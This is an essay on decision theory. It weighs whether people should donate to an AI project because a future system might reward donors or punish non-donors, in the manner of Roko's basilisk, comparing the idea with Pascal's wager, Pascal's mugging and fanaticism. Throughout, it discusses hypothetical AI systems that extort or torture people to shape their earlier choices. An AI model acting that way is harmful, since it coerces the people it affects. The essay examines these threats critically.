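Pascal was right to lower his estimate when the first offer rose. But he arguably erred in settling on a probability for the magical offer before he knew its size. A contributor makes the same mistake if she first estimates the chance that a future system will reward people and then lets somebody else choose the size of the reward.

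If a contributor's $1,000 gift has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of securing the payoff, the payoff has to be worth more than $1 quadrillion to her, which is several times what the whole world produces in a year. If she values a happy year at $100,000, she needs the following payoffs:

| Chance that the gift secures the payoff | Payoff needed | In happy years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | 100 |
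| 1 in a million | $1 billion | 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | $1 trillion | 10 million |
| 1 in a trillion | $1 quadrillion | 10 billion |

A very advanced system might conceivably keep someone alive for 10 million years, so even the third row isn't absurd. But nobody can tell whether the chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, and whoever makes the argument can promise as many extra years as they like.

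### Limits on value and on probability

You can refuse the bet if you think making a reward longer adds less and less value. Suppose no reward of any length would be worth more than $10 billion to you. Then a $1,000 gift can't be worthwhile if its chance of securing the reward is below 1 in 10 million.

A bounded utility function leads to odd choices near its limit. Suppose you are certain of a reward worth 99.95 per cent of the maximum, and somebody offers to exchange it for one that lasts a trillion times longer but has a 0.1 per cent chance of giving you nothing. You would have to refuse, because the offer's expected utility is at most 99.9 per cent of the maximum.

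A limit is also more plausible for rewards than for penalties. The ten-billionth happy year may well add little to a life, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that additional years of bad life don't seem to become less bad. Someone who appeals to a limit to dismiss promised rewards might therefore still have to take Roko's threat seriously.

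Monton proposes ignoring very small probabilities, an idea that Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, traces to the eighteenth century. This fits how most people would treat the mugger. But the threshold is hard to set, and wherever you put it, a chance just below it is ignored while one just above it counts in full. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a LessWrong post, defends the idea but describes its own threshold as still somewhat arbitrary.

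You also have to decide how finely to divide the possibilities, because any outcome will fall below the threshold if you describe it in enough detail. For example, the chance that a system will reward you on a particular day is lower than the chance that it will reward you at all. The philosopher Nicholas Smith prefers a rule that never ignores an outcome of a bet with finitely many outcomes, but that rule can't help you refuse a contributor's wager, which may have only two outcomes.

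Thresholds also cause problems for groups. If a million people each ignore a separate one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a disaster, together they ignore a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Neither thresholds nor bounded utility is generally accepted as a remedy, and LessWrong users were still posting about both in October 2025.

### Doubting the claim more as the stake rises

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason to lower the probability as the claimed stake rises. If one person can decide the fate of X people, very few of those X people can have that power. So before you look at any evidence, your chance of being the one who decides is roughly 1/X. When you multiply this by X lives, X cancels out, and the value of the mugger's offer depends on how strong his evidence is rather than on the number he names. An ordinary penalty for the complexity of his story then makes an offer without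 evidence almost worthless.

Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and describes its main drawback in a 2013 post, *Pascal's Muggle*. Suppose the mugger claims he can save a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). If you start from a probability of one in a googolplex, nothing he does can convince you. Even if he tore open the sky, it would be more likely that your brain cells had rearranged themselves by chance to create the illusion. You would also have to reject a well-supported theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could create that many people.

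The penalty doesn't cause this problem when the stakes are smaller. Yudkowsky supposes that the future of the reachable universe could amount to about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that it depends on the roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived. He puts the prior probability of being in such a position at around 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and your eyes send your brain far more than that every second. Yudkowsky finds the penalty unsatisfying but can't think of a better prior than one that penalises both leverage and complexity.

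Hanson's reasoning is about influence over other people, while Roko's donor is mainly worried about herself, but she could perhaps apply the same reasoning to the years of her own life. In a life of 10 billion years, hardly any year could decide how all the others go, so the chance that this is the decisive year would be roughly 1 in 10 billion. Promising her a longer life would then add nothing to the expected value of her gift.

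*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It concedes that some long shots would still be worth taking under a prior that penalises large stakes, and that strong evidence could make others worth considering again. These concessions seem reasonable, since a contributor who has strong evidence about a future system should presumably act on it.

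Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more concerned with how people arrive at their estimates. In his 2011 post *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, he argued that a rough calculation of a gift's value is only weak evidence of its real value, and that donors should combine it with what they already know about similar gifts.

Suppose the values of such gifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A rough calculation puts the value of one gift at X, with a standard error that is also X. Combining this calculation with the bell curve gives a best estimate of X/(X² + 1). If the calculation gives 10, the best estimate is about 0.1, and if it gives 1,000, the best estimate is about 0.001. So when X is above 1, a larger claimed value makes the gift less attractive.

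The result depends on both assumptions. A bell curve makes extremely valuable gifts almost impossible, so if a few gifts are millions of times better than average, this method will miss them. The method also lowers careful estimates much less. An estimate of 10 with a standard error of only 1 becomes 5. Karnofsky was objecting to charities that offer no strong evidence beyond the size of the stakes, and he didn't claim that his adjustment rules out every charity working on existential risk.

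*AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay in the newsletter Thing of Things, describes the optimiser's curse. The option that looks best is likely to be one you have overestimated, and the overestimate tends to be larger for speculative options. A contributor who searches for the future system with the highest expected reward is therefore likely to pick one whose prospects she has greatly overestimated.

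### The defence of fanaticism

Some philosophers think that all these attempts to avoid the bet fail. In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any modest good that is certain. More exactly, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and nothing otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

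Wilkinson defends this view with a case he calls Dyson's Wager. You have $2,000 to give away. One charity will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Giving to this charity has a minute chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. If Wilkinson is right, the second charity is the better choice even when that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

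Wilkinson admits that most people find this absurd, but he doesn't trust their intuitions about small probabilities. He cites research in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another study, many people considered an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

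He also argues that avoiding fanaticism leads to worse problems. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate one of them with a story about the devil. You are about to die, but God has given you a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange makes the reward ten times longer and reduces its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each one seems worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket is for 1 followed by 50,000 zeros years, but the chance that it works is below 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night.

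Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such choices has to accept one of three things:

- Reckless theories recommend giving up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of something enormous, which is roughly what Wilkinson calls fanaticism.
- Timid theories sometimes recommend refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk.
- Non-transitive theories allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

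Their devil example illustrates the reasoning. If each exchange is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, however unlikely it is to work. To avoid that conclusion, you have to reject at least one of the exchanges or give up transitivity.

Timidity can make remote events matter to your decision. If value has an upper limit, how much one more happy life adds can depend on how many happy lives there have already been. Your choice between two charities could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. This is very odd if you aim to do good for everyone, but less odd if you care only about your own life, since it seems natural that the value of another year depends on the years you have already had.

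Recklessness has problems too. It conflicts with plausible principles for comparing bets whose payoffs have no upper limit, and it ranks any chance of an infinite payoff above every certain finite one, as Pascal's wager does. It is also hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if you are unsure which theory is right and handle that uncertainty by maximising expected utility, giving any credence to a reckless theory makes you reckless.

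Wilkinson also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism may know that she would prefer the long shot whatever she learned about the people of ancient India, yet refuse to prefer it before she has learned anything about them. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, found that the general principles behind this argument and the one about remote events are inconsistent with fanaticism, although narrower versions of those principles support it.

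The dispute leaves premise 4 in doubt, since every proposed view has strange results. But fanaticism alone wouldn't justify a gift to an AI project. Wilkinson chose a case with many separate lives because there may be a limit to how much value one person's life can contribute, but Roko's threat and the promise of a reward both concern one person's future. A fanatic who cares about everyone would also have to compare the gift with every other long shot, including research on positronium.

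### The ordinary case for funding AI safety

Critics sometimes describe all concern about dangerous AI as a version of Pascal's wager. In 2026 the writer Cory Doctorow made the comparison after several events with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had insisted that it was irresponsible not to take precautions, because superhuman AI might do terrible things.

The comparison would be fair if safety advocates relied on a tiny chance of extinction, but the chances they give are much larger. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years. The author's own guess is about 1 per cent, and the essay notes that people reason about such chances all the time. People who think the danger is high are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so the workers' answers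 may be too high. But even a hundredth of the author's guess is 1 in 10,000, which is far more than one in a trillion.

The case for funding this work is also causal. A donor pays researchers, and their work may make a system less dangerous, whether or not the system ever learns who paid.

A reader who works in AI safety suggested a better version of the criticism, which is that even if the risk is substantial, one typical person may be able to change it only by a vanishingly small amount. Suppose an extra $10 billion of research would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and every dollar contributes equally. A $1,000 gift would then reduce the risk by one in a billion.

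With about 8 billion people alive, that is still worth eight lives in expectation. If the research were a hundred times less effective, the gift would save 0.08 lives in expectation, or one life per $12,500. GiveWell estimated in 2019 that a leading malaria charity prevented a young child's death for every $3,710 it received. So the gift could be excellent or mediocre depending on how effective the research is, which nobody knows well. Karnofsky's warning about rough estimates applies to this calculation too.

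The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* includes the reply that working on such problems is no more a mugging than voting is. One vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but many votes together do. In the example above, 10 million people who each gave $1,000 would together achieve the full reduction of one percentage point. In Roko's argument, by contrast, the probability is small mainly because the premises are doubtful, and if they are false, 10 million contributors get nothing, just as one would.

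This difference also matters if you ignore small probabilities. You might dismiss both gifts if you consider only one donor's effect, but you could still support the gift to safety research if you consider what all the donors do together. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, discounting small probabilities can protect you from Pascal's mugging without making the far future unimportant.

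Some arguments for reducing existential risk come closer to Pascal's. If septillions of people could live in the far future, even a 1 in a sextillion chance of helping them seems to outweigh anything you could do for people alive today. But it is doubtful that so many people will live, and a high risk of extinction makes it less likely. If humanity faced a 20 per cent risk of extinction every century, it could expect to last only about five centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad argues, in an abstract published by the Global Priorities Institute, that pessimism about existential risk therefore tends to reduce the value of preventing it. A donor can avoid this difficulty by counting only people alive today, as in the example of the $1,000 gift.

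## Rival possible systems and the objection that the wager proves too much

If you are willing to act on a one-in-a-billion chance that a future system will reward you, you also have to consider other chances that small. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* gives an example. The main effect of your life might be to delay a stranger on his way home, so that he and his wife conceive a child slightly later, and the child turns out to be the wisest person in history. This gives you no reason to delay strangers, because you might just as easily prevent such a child from being born. Premise 5 of the argument for contributing is that future systems are different, and that no rival possibility cancels your reason to give.

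### The many-gods objection to Pascal

Pascal's table had only one God in it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God*, an article by the philosopher Paul Saka, illustrates this with two gods:

| Your choice | Payoff if Yahweh is the real god | Payoff if Allah is the real god |
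|---|---|---|
| Serve Yahweh | +∞ | −∞ |
| Serve Allah | −∞ | +∞ |

If each god has some chance of existing, either choice has an expected utility of ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

A believer can answer that worshipping some god is still better than worshipping none. Critics therefore add a god who prefers unbelievers. The "Professor's God" rewards people who remain sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who believe out of self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a "perverse master" who punishes people who wager for him. It also points out that infinite rewards needn't come from gods, since a supreme pleasure machine might provide them whatever you believed. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky thought the many possible gods easily disposed of the original wager, because you can say that the infinities cancel.

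Duncan argues in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* that a tiny chance of a god who favours sceptics is not enough to defeat Pascal. Suppose you can have one of two lottery tickets, both offering infinite happiness. Somebody draws a marble from an urn of a million, only one of which is white. The first ticket wins unless the white marble is drawn, and the second wins only if it is. Both tickets have infinite expected utility, but you should obviously take the one that nearly always wins. The sceptic likewise has to compare the chance of a god who favours sceptics with the chance of Pascal's God.

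To make the comparison possible, Duncan replaces infinity with an enormous finite value, H. Let p be the probability of a god who saves only Christians and s the probability of a god who saves only sceptics. If f is the net worldly cost of becoming a Christian, Christianity is the better bet when

p − s > f/H

As H grows, f/H approaches zero, so in practice the answer depends on whether p is greater than s.

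Duncan thinks the New Testament provides very weak evidence for the Christian-favouring god, while no scripture supports the rival god. But he also thinks that a god who left people without enough evidence would be a little less unjust if he rewarded those who had respected the lack of it. He puts the probability of each god at a small fraction of 1 per cent, and doubts that people can estimate with the "exquisite precision" needed to say which is more likely. Christians may well disagree with his view of scripture, but someone considering a gift to an AI project has no scripture to use as evidence.

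### The sum over possible systems

The same comparison works for any number of future systems. For each possible system i, let pᵢ be the probability that it comes to exist and follows through. Let aᵢ be what you get from it if you contribute and bᵢ what you get if you refrain. If your gift is too small to change these probabilities noticeably, and c is its cost, you should contribute when

Σ pᵢ × (aᵢ − bᵢ) > c

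A system that treats everybody alike adds nothing to the sum, because aᵢ equals bᵢ. Most systems that people might build are probably like this. The sum therefore depends on the balance among the systems that would treat you differently because of your gift.

Systems that would hold the gift against you are easy to describe. In Roth's (2022) short story *Roko’s Wager*, the basilisk takes revenge on the people who helped to create it, because they brought it into a "world of boredom and pain", and leaves alone those who tried to stop them. Another system might punish anyone who gives in to threats, to make threats less profitable. A third might favour a rival project and regard your money as help for its competitor.

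Suppose you are considering a $1,000 gift, and three possible systems would treat you differently because of it. The stakes are $10 trillion in each case.

| Possible system | Probability | What your gift changes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards contributors | 3 in a billion | +$10 trillion | +$30,000 |
| Punishes people who give in to threats | 2 in a billion | −$10 trillion | −$20,000 |
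| Favours a rival project | 1.5 in a billion | −$10 trillion | −$15,000 |
| Total | | | −$5,000 |

After the cost of the gift, you lose $6,000 in expectation. But if the chance of the system that rewards contributors is 4 in a billion instead of 3, you gain $5,000 in expectation, or $4,000 after the cost of the gift. You break even at 3.6 in a billion.

The system that rewards contributors is the most likely of the three in both versions, yet in the original version you should keep your money. So a supporter of the argument has to show that this system outweighs all its rivals together, not just that it is more probable than any one of them.

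Nobody can estimate such probabilities closely enough to tell 3 in a billion from 4. If each of the three original figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the total could be anywhere from −$347,000 to +$296,500. Averaging over this uncertainty would give a single number, but its sign would depend on how you weighted the possible values.

Making every payoff in the table a thousand times larger doesn't help either, because the total would then be −$5 million. You could make the total positive by increasing only the promised reward, but somebody else could then increase one of the penalties. A penalty ten times as large has the same effect at a tenth of the probability. Hájek raised a similar worry about religions, whose followers could keep promising better heavens than their rivals.

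### Reasons to expect an imbalance

In a LessWrong exchange about extortion by future systems, one user was frightened of the basilisk, while another thought that people know too little about such systems to say what they would want. The frightened user agreed that the uncertainty was large but denied that it made the probabilities cancel out. This user argued that you can't predict the exact moves of Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human, but you can still expect it to sacrifice a pawn more readily than a queen.

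An exact balance would be a remarkable coincidence, but you still need to know which side is heavier. In chess you can work this out from a short list of rules. The closest thing to a rule for future systems is that most of them would prefer to exist, but this is equally true of rival systems, and you can't infer from it whether any of them would reward or punish people afterwards. When the other user asked what the system would want people to do, the answer was whatever would make it more likely to exist. A donor can't work out from that which project to fund, or even whether to speed up AI development or make it safer.

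The frightened user also argued that a simple basilisk is more likely than one that tortures people for obeying the simple basilisk. This is reasonable for rivals whose descriptions refer to the original. If describing such a rival takes 10 more bits, it starts out about 1,000 times less likely under the formal version of Occam's razor. But "reward donors to project A" is no simpler than "reward donors to project B". A system that punishes people for giving in to threats may also have a good reason to do so. The other user compared giving in to paying danegeld, the tribute that English kings paid to Viking raiders. Once you pay the most aggressive extortionists, others have a reason to threaten you too, including some who want the opposite.

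Another reply is that the AIs humans are likely to build come from a tiny part of the range of possible minds. In a separate LessWrong discussion, someone argued that there are too many possible AIs to worry about any one of them, since another might punish you for helping the first. A commenter answered that people build AI to do useful things, which hardly any possible mind could do. The frightened user made a similar point about a system that wants to fill the universe with spherical water planets, arguing that nobody is likely to build a second system that wants the exact opposite.

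These replies refute the idea that every system has an equally likely opposite. But the rivals in the table don't depend on that idea, and human designers may make some of them more likely. People compete, resent what others have done to them and look down on those who give in to bullies. A system that people built seems more likely to share these attitudes than a mind chosen at random. The commenter also conceded that the many-gods conclusion might still be right after accounting for the skewed distribution.

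The frightened user thought Roko's version might be more likely than its rivals because it is a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that people who can't communicate settle on because it stands out. Far more people have heard of a system that punishes non-contributors than of one that punishes contributors, so a system would influence more people by punishing non-contributors. The other user replied that a policy's fame among largely clueless humans has very little effect on which system comes to exist. The frightened user agreed, but thought that fame could still affect what a system chose to do.

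That is the best argument in the exchange for an imbalance, though it isn't clear how strong it is. A famous threat is also the one people are most likely to have decided to ignore, and Roko's and Horosphere's versions of the basilisk make nearly opposite demands.

The philosopher Jeff Jordan defended Pascal similarly, by counting only gods with a living tradition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this policy is difficult to distinguish from prejudice. Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, adds that by Jordan's standard, the first Christians and Muslims should have rejected their own religions. The first people to read Roko's post would likewise have had to dismiss it, and today's readers would have to take it seriously mainly because others hadn't dismissed it.

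### Grouping the systems together

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* defines the basilisk as either a single possible system or a class of equivalent ones. If all the systems in the class would reward the same conduct, you can add their probabilities, which would make the positive side of the sum much larger. The frightened user suggested that systems without human values might form such a class. They could differ about everything else and still agree to influence people who might help create any of them.

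The other user didn't see why systems without human values would be allies. They would probably differ from each other as much as from a system with human values, and making one more likely makes another less likely. Systems with roughly human values might be the largest group, because partial success in alignment would produce similar goals, while failures would produce goals that vary widely. The frightened user replied that a slightly altered superintelligence might consider itself almost the same being. That could unite very similar systems, but probably not the products of competing projects.

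A gift to one system might not count against you with its competitors, depending on how they view gifts to rivals. Suppose ten projects are equally likely to produce a system that rewards its own donors, and you give to one of them. If the other nine systems would treat you as if you had given nothing, the gift still counts in your favour. But if each would penalise you for helping a competitor, and the penalty is more than a ninth of the reward, the gift counts against you overall.

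In *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Jackson and Rogers discuss a religious version of this problem, which they attribute to Homer Simpson: if we have chosen the wrong god, going to church just makes the right one angrier. They reply that many religions ask for the same things, such as prayer and help for the poor, so a god might prefer someone who practises the wrong religion to someone who practises none. They compare two children you have invited to your wedding anniversary. One brings a present that isn't quite what you wanted, and the other ignores the invitation and says you don't exist.

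Some gifts might please many possible future systems. One LessWrong user suggested that nearly any AI would benefit from donations to AI research in general. A gift to a particular company is more like joining a particular church, because a system from a rival company might have preferred no gift at all. A system that would exist only if progress were slower might also object to donations to general research.

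### Whether defences of Pascal help a contributor

Jackson and Rogers include rival gods in the wager's decision table and rank them. They give each afterlife a finite value per day and compare the totals as the number of days grows, instead of multiplying by infinity. An eternity at 100 units a day is then 100 times as good as an eternity at 1 unit a day, although both totals are infinite.

In their example, a man called Peter divides his credence among eight worldviews. He gives half to atheism, 3 per cent each to Islam, Hinduism and Mormonism, and 1 per cent to Christianity. Over 100 years, atheism is his best choice. Over 100 trillion years, the best choice is a version of Buddhism whose rewards last that long. As the period grows without limit, he should choose Islam, because it has the same credence as Hinduism and Mormonism but, in the example, a more severe penalty for unbelievers.

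The method shows that rival gods don't make every choice equally good. But Peter's answer would change if he raised his credence in Hinduism from 3 to 5 per cent and lowered his credence in atheism to match. He should then choose Hinduism instead. Peter can perhaps say whether he finds one religion nearly twice as plausible as another, since he can read their texts and talk to their followers. A contributor has to make similar comparisons between probabilities of a few in a billion, for systems that nobody has designed.

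Jackson and Rogers also consider the objection that you could invent infinitely many gods. They answer that any decision involves infinitely many possibilities, and that people always leave most of them out. This is sensible when you are deciding whether to take an umbrella, but much less so when the possibility you want to act on is itself extremely improbable. The Internet Encyclopedia's article criticizes Pascal's defenders on this point, arguing that if the stakes are high enough to make an unlikely god matter, you can't dismiss another god just for being unlikely.

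Pasternack tries to rule out invented gods by asking what a person must assume to make a wager at all, without appealing to evidence or tradition. You can't bet on a trickster such as the Norse god Loki, because what he will do has no stable connection to your choice. Betting on a god who saves everybody is pointless, since you will get the same reward anyway. If a deceiver has corrupted your arithmetic, you can't trust the calculation that led you to bet on him.

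A god who rewards people for wearing purple slippers indoors is harder to exclude. Pasternack says that if purple slippers were the most important thing in life, you would be too badly wrong about value to trust your calculations, and if they are as trivial as they seem, the god is unjust. He then relies on Kant's view that practical reason must presuppose a world in which happiness goes to those who deserve it. He admits that these constraints don't completely answer the many-gods objection, and the last will persuade only people who accept something like Kant's view.

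The rival AI systems in the table pass most of these tests. They follow stable policies, treat people differently according to what they did and do not interfere with your arithmetic. It is also much easier to understand why an AI would favour its own funders over a competitor's than why it would care about slippers. The Kantian test might exclude some rivals, but it would also exclude Roko's system, which tortures people who have already given generously.

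Pasternack's tests are also limited because they mostly concern what a person can sensibly bet on. He points out that you can't sincerely wager on a god who forbids wagering. But such a god could still punish you for wagering and reward people who never had. You have to count that possibility even if you can't bet on it, just as a contributor has to count a system that punishes people who respond to wagers.

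*Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection* (Saka 2001) rejects both Jordan's appeal to tradition and the philosopher George Schlesinger's appeal to the simplest religious hypothesis. Even if you accept such a filter, it may leave too many possibilities. The Internet Encyclopedia's example is a form of Buddhism without a god, in which you attain nirvana only by clearing your mind, so filling it with belief in God would keep you from salvation. Jackson and Rogers could add this possibility to their table, so Saka's criticism weakens their version less than it weakens Jordan's. They would still need a reason to give it a lower credence.

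### The objection that the argument proves too much

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning also supports conclusions that you can't accept. Many versions of the case for contributing use reasoning of this form:

1. If you do X, you might receive a benefit so large that it outweighs the small chance of receiving it.
2. You know of nothing that cancels this reason.
3. Therefore, you should do X.

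The wager for giving $1,000 to an AI project has the same form as wagers for giving your wallet to Pascal's mugger, joining a religion that saves only its own members, or funding a competing AI project whose future system would punish anyone who helped the first one. If an imaginative story is enough to establish the premises of one wager, it is enough for the others. You would then have to both fund the first project and not fund it, join several religions that each forbid joining the others, and keep paying muggers until you ran out of money.

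Since you can't do all this, either at least one premise is false or the rule that takes you from the premises to the conclusion is wrong. The objection doesn't show which. You might reject the rule because it gives too much weight to tiny probabilities or lets the value of a reward grow without limit. You might deny that a future system would follow through. Or you might decide that the rival claims make step 2 false, which means rejecting premise 5.

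Someone who accepts fanaticism can take this last option. She can add up every possibility and do whatever has the highest total, without having to obey everyone who describes an enormous reward. The objection therefore doesn't refute fanaticism, but it does refute anyone who hears about one future system and contributes without considering the rest.

Jackson and Rogers answer the related argument that you shouldn't wager because wagering is relevantly similar to paying Pascal's mugger, which you shouldn't do. They doubt that the two cases are similar enough. They also point out that people who ask for donations to prevent nuclear war or runaway superintelligence could be accused of using the mugger's strategy, yet it may sometimes be rational to give. If so, something must distinguish the good requests from the bad ones.

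Another reply to Pascal's mugging is that nearly every decision might affect an infinite reward in the afterlife, so the mugger's finite offer is negligible by comparison. This would justify refusing the mugger, but it would also defeat most arguments for contributing to a future AI project, because a finite reward or punishment, such as ten trillion dollars or a million years of torture, would matter only as a tiebreaker after you had considered heaven and hell.

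### Probabilities that evidence can change

Evidence could help distinguish the good requests if it affects one side of the sum much more than the other. Ordinary funding for AI safety has rival possibilities too, since research meant to make AI safer might help developers build dangerous systems sooner. But people can look at what earlier research led to, run experiments and ask who uses the results. They may still disagree about the probabilities, which new information could change.

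A promised reward could also have this kind of support. Suppose a developer publishes a rule that its system will pay $1 million to each recorded donor, and you think there is a 1 per cent chance that it will succeed and keep the rule. A $1,000 gift then has an expected return of $10,000. A 2 in a billion chance of a rival system that would take $1 million from you for making the gift reduces that return by a fifth of a cent. Even if the chance were 20 in a billion, the reduction would be only 2 cents, so you don't need a precise estimate.

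This doesn't deal with every rival. If somebody describes a system that would impose a $10 trillion penalty with the same probability of 2 in a billion, the expected loss is $20,000, which is more than the well-supported reward is worth. You could balance this against equally remote rewards, but then you would again have to estimate probabilities of a few in a billion. To rely on the developer's rule, you also need a reason to ignore such improbable outcomes, or a limit on how much any payoff can count. Philosophers disagree about both, although people do something similar when they buy insurance without considering the rewards and punishments of every possible god.

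The developer's rule is also an ordinary causal reason to contribute. A version based on acausal dependence would need different evidence. Researchers can already test how AI models behave in problems like Newcomb's, and might find that later systems tend to follow policies they would have chosen in advance. But such a system's policy could be to reward contributors, to punish people who give in to threats, or to do neither. A donor would need evidence about which of these it would choose and whether her own decision depended on that choice.
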